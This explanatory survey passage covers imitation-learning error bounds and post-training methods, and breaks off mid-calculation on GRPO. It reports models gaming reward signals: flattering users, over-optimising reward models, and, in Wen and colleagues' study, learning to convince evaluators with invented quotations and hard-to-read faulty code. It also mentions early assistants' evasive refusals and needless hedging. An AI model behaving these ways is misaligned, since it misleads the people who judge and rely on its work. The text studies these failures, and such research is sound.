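Suppose a learner makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, independently each time. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. These figures don't show how much harm a mistake does. If the learner recovers at the next step, 100 steps contain one mistake on average, but if the mistake leads to a situation the recordings never covered, many more can follow.

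Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert reaches, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon$$

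The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. Once it has left, training on the recordings no longer limits its error rate, so it can make mistakes on up to $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\epsilon$ on the expected number of mistakes.

This is a worst case, but some tasks show the same growth. Ross and colleagues cite one in which the expected number of mistakes is

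$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

A learner that copies one of two symbols along a chain produces exactly this many wrong symbols. Each step should repeat the previous symbol, so after a slip the learner keeps copying the wrong one until a second slip restores the right one. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 wrong symbols instead of one. As long as slips are rare over the whole chain, doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of wrong symbols.

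### Correction in the situations the learner reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

The limit then becomes

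$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the limit on the added cost grows in proportion to the length $T$. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the limit quadratic again.

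Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Extra laps from a human driver didn't help a controller that only copied the driver, because the laps were similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

DAgger shows that the preceding text and the next step in a training example can come from different sources. In SFT, the same source supplies both. In DAgger, the learner's actions produce the situation, but the expert supplies the next step. In RL, the model supplies both, and a score is used to separate good steps from bad ones. The theory of compounding errors gives a reason to let the model write the preceding text, but not to use the model's own next step as the target.

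### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that copying need not lead to quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues fix the error rate per step and let the length grow. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, $n$, and study a learner trained with the same loss as SFT. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's shortfall in expected total reward is then at most

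$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a sequence can earn. The length doesn't appear. If a whole response earns one score between 0 and 1, then $R=1$ and length makes no difference to the limit. If every step can earn 1, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

The proof considers whole sequences rather than single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a sequence is the same whichever of them is acting. If that chance is low on the expert's recordings, it is also low on the learner's own runs. Training with this loss keeps it at around $1/n$, however long the sequences are. The chance of a first mistake at each step must therefore fall as sequences get longer, whereas in the earlier example it stayed at 1%.

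The result also holds only if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) does. Otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length, and the quadratic growth can return. When the expert acts partly at random, as people do when choosing words, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert for corrections doesn't help in that worst case.

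In Foster and colleagues' own tests, the shortfall grew with length for a transformer that had to close brackets in the right order, but not for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. They attribute the growth to the bracket task itself, since longer strings of brackets need a more complex expert.

The condition that the learner can represent its source probably fails for a large language model, because no network of limited size captures everyone who writes on the web. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyse that case with the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that never exceeds 2. They construct an example in which the best available model is within $\epsilon^2$ of the source, but next-token training produces one at a distance of order $\epsilon^2T$.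 They also prove that every loss that adds up separate terms for each token, including those used in DAgger and similar methods, incurs a factor of order $T$ in the worst case. Letting the learner write the context therefore doesn't fully make up for a network that can't represent its source.

### Compounding errors in language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models perform worse when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that training on context the model wrote itself can help. The experiments don't establish whether errors grow linearly or quadratically with length, so applying either growth rate to language models is still conjecture.

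Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with numerical values and had them keep a running total of the values as words came in. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, so a wrong earlier total didn't by itself make the next turn wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too.

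Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected by mistakes in their earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The RL that trained these models to reason may have shifted them from continuing the context towards succeeding at the task. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier history also reduced the problem in models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so it doesn't show that RL fixes the problem.

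A mistake can also persist without causing new ones, as in the chain of copied symbols. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

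Two studies of coding agents tested corrections as a training method. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first confirmed the drift that the theory predicts. They compared the histories of models that had learned by copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude's own. The gap widened as the runs went on, apart from a brief dip early on. For training, they let the student start a task and had the expert take over partway.

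The 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on 961 corrected runs plus 961 expert runs raised it to 39.0%. The best mixture reached 40.0% when the loss excluded the student's part of each corrected run, but only 31.8% when the loss included it. Fine-tuning the student only on its own successful runs made it much worse than before. The student's text therefore helped as context but did harm as a training target. These experiments used SFT, which copies every step of a successful run and can't penalize any of them, so the results don't count against RL.

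*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. The teacher supplied the target for every turn. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Student | Before training | SFT on teacher's runs | On-policy distillation | DAgger-style |
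|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 29.8% |

With 466 tasks, each trained model's score has a standard error of about two points, so the half-point gap between SFT and on-policy distillation in the smaller model could easily be chance. The mixed method did better than on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote all of the context. Li and colleagues explain that a weak student's early runs often fail, which leaves the teacher correcting runs that can no longer succeed. The two methods also used different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the context.

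### Self-delusion: treating a choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem, which can remain even after a learner has copied its expert perfectly. In the paper's example game, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

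In the recordings, the opened box always contains the prize. When the model plays, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random. It then predicts the result from its own choice. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. The prediction is

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

because $P(\theta\mid a)$ comes from the recordings, in which the choice of box reveals where the prize is. The model is certain of a prize that is there only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

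The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action imposed from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a lawn sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. Seeing it run tells you something about the time of year, but turning it on yourself doesn't. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention:

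$$P(\text{prize}\mid\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

The only change is that $P(\theta)$ replaces $P(\theta\mid a)$.

Real outcomes don't always correct the error during use. Another example from Ortega and colleagues has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own plays as the expert's counts each play of a machine as six-to-one evidence that this machine is the best, compared with any other. A loss is only three-to-one evidence against it, so the model's odds on the machine double even after a loss. In two of the three sample runs, the model settled on a wrong machine. When its plays were treated as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three.

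### Why real outcomes help, and when nothing needs correcting

Training on the model's own choices and their real outcomes can correct self-delusion. In the box game, the model would open boxes at random and find a frog half the time. Its choices no longer depend on where the prize is, so the frequency of prizes after each choice equals the probability under intervention. Ordinary next-token training on these records then teaches the model to predict a prize with probability one half. In the full method, an expert who knows the hidden facts also shows what the right choice would have been.

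This correction resembles DAgger, but it solves a different problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while self-delusion persists however capable the model is and however many recordings it has. Recordings alone also generally lack the information the correction needs. If the model opens a box that the expert left closed, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and a different recording may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. This result doesn't contradict that of Foster and colleagues, who assume that the expert sees the same situation as the learner.

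A model also keeps its false certainty if it trains on text in which it wrote both the choice and the outcome ("I open box 1 and find the prize"). To correct that certainty, the outcome has to come from the world.

When no hidden knowledge separates the expert from the learner, there is nothing to correct. If a note on the table says where the prize is, and the model can read it, then

$$P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)=P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,\mathrm{do}(a))$$

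and plain copying works. The effect is also small when the prompt, or what the model observes later, reveals nearly everything the expert knew. Summarising a document that is in the prompt carries little risk of this kind. The risk is greater when the model states a detail that the original writer could check and the model can't.

Ortega and colleagues argue that the idea extends to language models, but they don't test this with an experiment. People who write on the web often know things their text doesn't reveal. A model trained on that text may therefore treat its own guess as if someone who knew the answer had written it. RL could reduce this, since it trains the model on what follows its own choices, sometimes with real results from tools or checkers. But its loss covers only the tokens the model writes, so it doesn't directly teach the model to predict outcomes. The problem may also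 remain if the score doesn't penalise false certainty.

Self-delusion in language models and its reduction by RL are both conjectures, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either directly. Serval's false counter comes closest, but it involves no hidden knowledge, and a careful expert would also continue from the last number. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on an expert's choices, one with the hidden facts in view and one without, and then compare how certain each is after its own guesses.

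## Training recipes scored by people and by other models

Whether RL reduces false certainty depends on what the score rewards. A program can often score a sum or a piece of code. Requests for advice or a short story have no answer key, so developers have asked people, and later other language models, which of several answers is better. Developers' published recipes change several things at once, so interpreting a comparison requires knowing what it held constant.

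### InstructGPT, stage by stage

InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but OpenAI published figures for each of its stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the details of its three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI ran SFT on them.
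2. **Rankings.** For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. **RL.** The model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored them, and a KL penalty held the model close to its SFT version.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairs, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. Training assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

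$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so OpenAI set the average score of the contractors' demonstrations to zero.

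The score reflects how consistently people choose an answer, which can differ from how much better the answer is. If almost everyone slightly prefers a polite opening, answers that have one score much higher. Two contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors in its training data 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

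Each training stage improved the ratings. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The RL model trained on its own text, but it also learned from 33,000 sets of rankings that the SFT model never had, and its training used about twelve times as much compute. The 73% therefore combines the effects of all three differences. To isolate the effect of who wrote the text, OpenAI would have needed another run that used the same reward model, such as SFT on human-written answers that it scored highly.

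Another comparison in the same work kept the loss the same. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time. The choice of examples therefore mattered greatly even with ordinary SFT, although the comparison favoured OpenAI's own data because the test prompts came from the same platform as most of the training prompts.

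### What InstructGPT lost, and how OpenAI recovered it

RL made the model worse at several standard tests. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
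| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference answer, and higher is better in every row. In three of the four tests, RL on the model's own text lowered scores much more than SFT on human text did. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found the reverse in their experiments. The RL models started from SFT models other than those in the SFT column. These starting models were trained with fewer passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in, which should, if anything, have made the drop smaller. Part of the drop may come from a change of style, since a correct answer gets a lower overlap score when it is worded more fully than the reference.

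The remedy was to keep training on pretraining documents during RL. The full objective became

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}[\log\pi_\theta(z)]$$

where $z$ is a pretraining document and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. This recovered most of the losses with little effect on contractors' preferences. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, which sharply reduced the reward and still left losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty covers only answers to the RL prompts, while the pretraining documents cover much more ground.

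### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers. It starts from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, $\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

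$$r_A-r_B=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_\beta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

DPO replaces $\pi_\beta$ with the model being trained, puts this difference into the logistic formula, and adjusts the model to make people's recorded choices probable. In the earlier four-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, the optimum multiplied the odds of answer A over the wrong answer by $e^2$, so the bracket is 2. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, the difference in reward.

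The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two recorded answers. Both answers can become less probable during training, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

This is why it matters where the compared answers come from. If the model in training wrote them, the comparisons cover its usual answers and mistakes. Comparing other models' answers may instead teach it to choose between two answers it would rarely give, while leaving its own characteristic mistakes uncorrected.

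A weaker form of the problem affects RL with a reward model. The policy trains on its own fresh answers, but the reward model was trained on older ones. In InstructGPT, most of the ranked answers came from SFT models and only some from RL models. As RL changes the policy, the reward model scores text that is less and less like its own training data.

### Constitutional AI: written principles and a model as judge

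In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced part of the human judgment with a language model, to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for revising answers in the SFT stage, another 16 for comparing answers in the RL stage, and a few worked examples of each task.

Anthropic generated the SFT data with an assistant it had trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to be harmless. The assistant answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, critiqued its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the assistant first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then in the rewrite calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The assistant did four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts. Anthropic then fine-tuned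 a pretrained model on the rewrites and on the assistant's normal answers to ordinary requests.

In this stage, a pretrained model learned from text that the helpful assistant wrote, so the text was off-policy, even though people often describe the stage as a model correcting itself. The critiques added little for large models, which did nearly as well when asked directly for a rewrite. Many of the critiques were also inaccurate or overstated.

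For RL, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A second language model received both answers and one of the principles for comparing them in a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for the two options became the label, so a pair could be labeled 80% to 20% instead of as a simple win for one answer. A preference model (another name for a reward model) was trained on these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. RL then proceeded much as in InstructGPT.

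Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the compared answers and as the starting point for RL. They suspected this would help because the preference model would at first score text similar to its training data, but they did not report testing this.

Crowdworkers rated the final models as less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. The comparison does not show that a model judges harm better than people do, for two reasons:

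- The constitutional model began RL after SFT on the rewrites, while the model trained on human labels began RL as a pretrained model.
- The crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The human labels came from an earlier period without that instruction, when workers often rewarded evasion.

Models picked up noticeable habits whether people or other models scored their replies. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to contractors to reward humility. When trained for too long, Anthropic's constitutional model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting its principles to discourage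 overreaction seemed to help.

### Rubric graders

A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a rubric grader is a language model that scores each response against it. With a rubric grader, developers don't need to collect new comparisons whenever they change what they want. The wording of the rubric also becomes part of the training signal.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how much a rubric's wording can matter. They took 3,602 values from a catalogue of real conversations between people and AI systems and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, one rubric emphasised it and another played it down. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps.

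The experiment measured inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Models trained with the emphasised rubrics did this 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the paired rubrics. The experiment isolates the judge's effect unusually well, because both models learned from their own text with the same algorithm. However, the effect was small, and the researchers had looked for values likely to produce it. Rubrics for randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The result shows that well-meant criteria can encourage flattery, but not how often they do so in commercial training.

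### Over-optimising a reward model

Every reward model makes mistakes, and RL raises the probability of any answer that scores well, including those the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

Measuring reward model overoptimization directly would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy score and measured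 how the gold score changed.

They did this in two ways. One was RL, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves were close to

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd)$$

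The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gains, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The RL curve peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score is $b\,d^*$. It returns to the starting score at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A developer who watched only the proxy score would not see the decline.

With larger proxies, $b$ was smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

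Over-optimisation doesn't require learning from the model's own text. Best-of-$n$ sampling can cause it just by selecting answers with a faulty score, without training the policy. Results for DPO also support this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting the loss for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

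Who wrote the reward model's training text may matter more. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting new comparisons of the current model's outputs and retraining the reward model at regular intervals. Splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where one round's score peaks, two rounds would give a score 69% higher. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances of successive rounds add up.

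They also found no simple formula for the effect of more preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Using a gold model also means treating the labels as the truth, so this method can't show what happens when the people who provide the labels are wrong.

### Does preference data teach flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A common explanation is that people reward agreement when they compare answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large preference model trained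 on the same data.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though not always the strongest. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction 95% of the time. The rate was this high partly because the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the answer that agreed with the misconception still scored higher 45% of the time.

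Some forms of flattery increased during Claude 2's RL. They were already present when RL began, so earlier training must have contributed. Training against the preference model did not remove them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later separated appropriate agreement from flattery. They used three sets of human comparisons: one from crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), one from users of a public website who vote on two models' answers (Chatbot Arena), and one from annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). The overall gap in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same gap for cases where the user made an invalid moral or personal claim.

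| Dataset | Overall gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In many cases the user's claim was true, so agreement was the right response. The explanation that people simply reward flattery therefore looks too strong. But Chatbot Arena votes strongly favoured agreement in some cases where it was wrong. These votes are user ratings, which some developers have used as a reward, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o flattery incident in 2025. The data also can't show directly what a model will learn. For example, a model could pick up a general habit of agreeing from cases where agreement was correct.

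Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage at which flattery appears. They ran three tests on successive checkpoints of three open models: whether the model gives up a correct answer when challenged, whether it sides with the user's stated opinion, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. The numbers are percentages, and higher means more flattery.

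| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
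| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. By the end of SFT, every model had reached at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. In one of the largest later increases, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during its final stage, which used RL with verifiable rewards.

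These results suggest that preference training isn't the main direct source of flattery in these models, but it could still be an indirect source. Much of the SFT data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. An open model may therefore learn flattery during SFT by copying answers from a model that a human judge had rewarded for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Their three models also used DPO or a similar method for preference training, so the study doesn't test RL with a reward model such as Claude 2's.

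### Learning to convince the evaluator

A person who checks an answer in a few minutes may approve one that only looks correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this mistake more likely.

They used two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came from either a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other, a model wrote programs and earned the reward if a program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

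Wen and colleagues then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows the change in how often people approved the model's output, and how often they accepted it when it was wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
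| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After RL, the model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. All of these models trained on their own text, so the difference came from the reward.

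Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later inspected the original code and found serious problems in the story task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models were never given the story, so they couldn't assess whether an argument was true. The model in training received only a short opening section, which, by GPT-4o's assessment, lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. Sounding convincing was therefore almost the only way for the model to earn a higher score.

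They reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time showing both models the full story and using a newer policy model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RL. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the added reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

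Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is true of many judges, but the original paper did not mention the restriction, and a developer would normally give both models the document. The human judgments in the table are still valid measurements of the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They show what RL can produce when the judge lacks the evidence, but we can infer much less from them about standard training with a well-informed judge. The reanalysis did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short, so the size of that effect is uncertain too.

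## Training recipes scored by answer checkers and by teacher models

Wen and colleagues' story task went wrong because the judge couldn't see the evidence. On some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing a final number with the known answer, or by running a piece of code to see whether it works. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward, and such rewards became central to post-training in 2025. Several large open models released in 2026 were also trained with feedback from teacher models, which score every token a student model writes.

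### What a checker scores and what it ignores

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known model trained this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, lists the checkable problems in its RL data:

- 26,000 mathematics questions, for which the checker compares the final answer with a reference
- 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes, for which it runs tests
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, for which it looks only at the chosen option
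- 15,000 logic problems, also with automatic checks.

Unlike a reward model, a checker applies the same rule to any text, however persuasive or unusual.

An answer checker scores only what its rule covers. If the rule covers only the final number, the reasoning before it can be wrong, unreadable or partly in another language without lowering the score. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training with answer checkers because their correctness was hard to determine, and it had no checker for creative writing.

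A model can also pass a check without doing the task. The science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess earned the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. A program can likewise pass weak tests and still fail on cases they don't cover. DeepSeek had to build its own tests for 7,655 contest problems whose original tests weren't public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The company used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. These tests are good at catching mistakes people had already made, but they could miss new kinds.

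Developers often add their own rules to the checker's. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the recipe for OLMo 2, gave zero reward to any response that didn't reach its end marker, even if the checker would have accepted the answer.

Many developers drop the KL penalty when they use a checker, because there is no reward model to over-optimise. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert broadly accepts this explanation and notes that the report on the Kimi K3 model never mentions KL in its RL objective. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty for R1 ($\beta=0.001$) but replaced the frozen reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore held the model near a recent version of itself rather than its starting point.

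### Eight answers, three of them correct

GRPO turns these scores into updates. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}=0.484$, so

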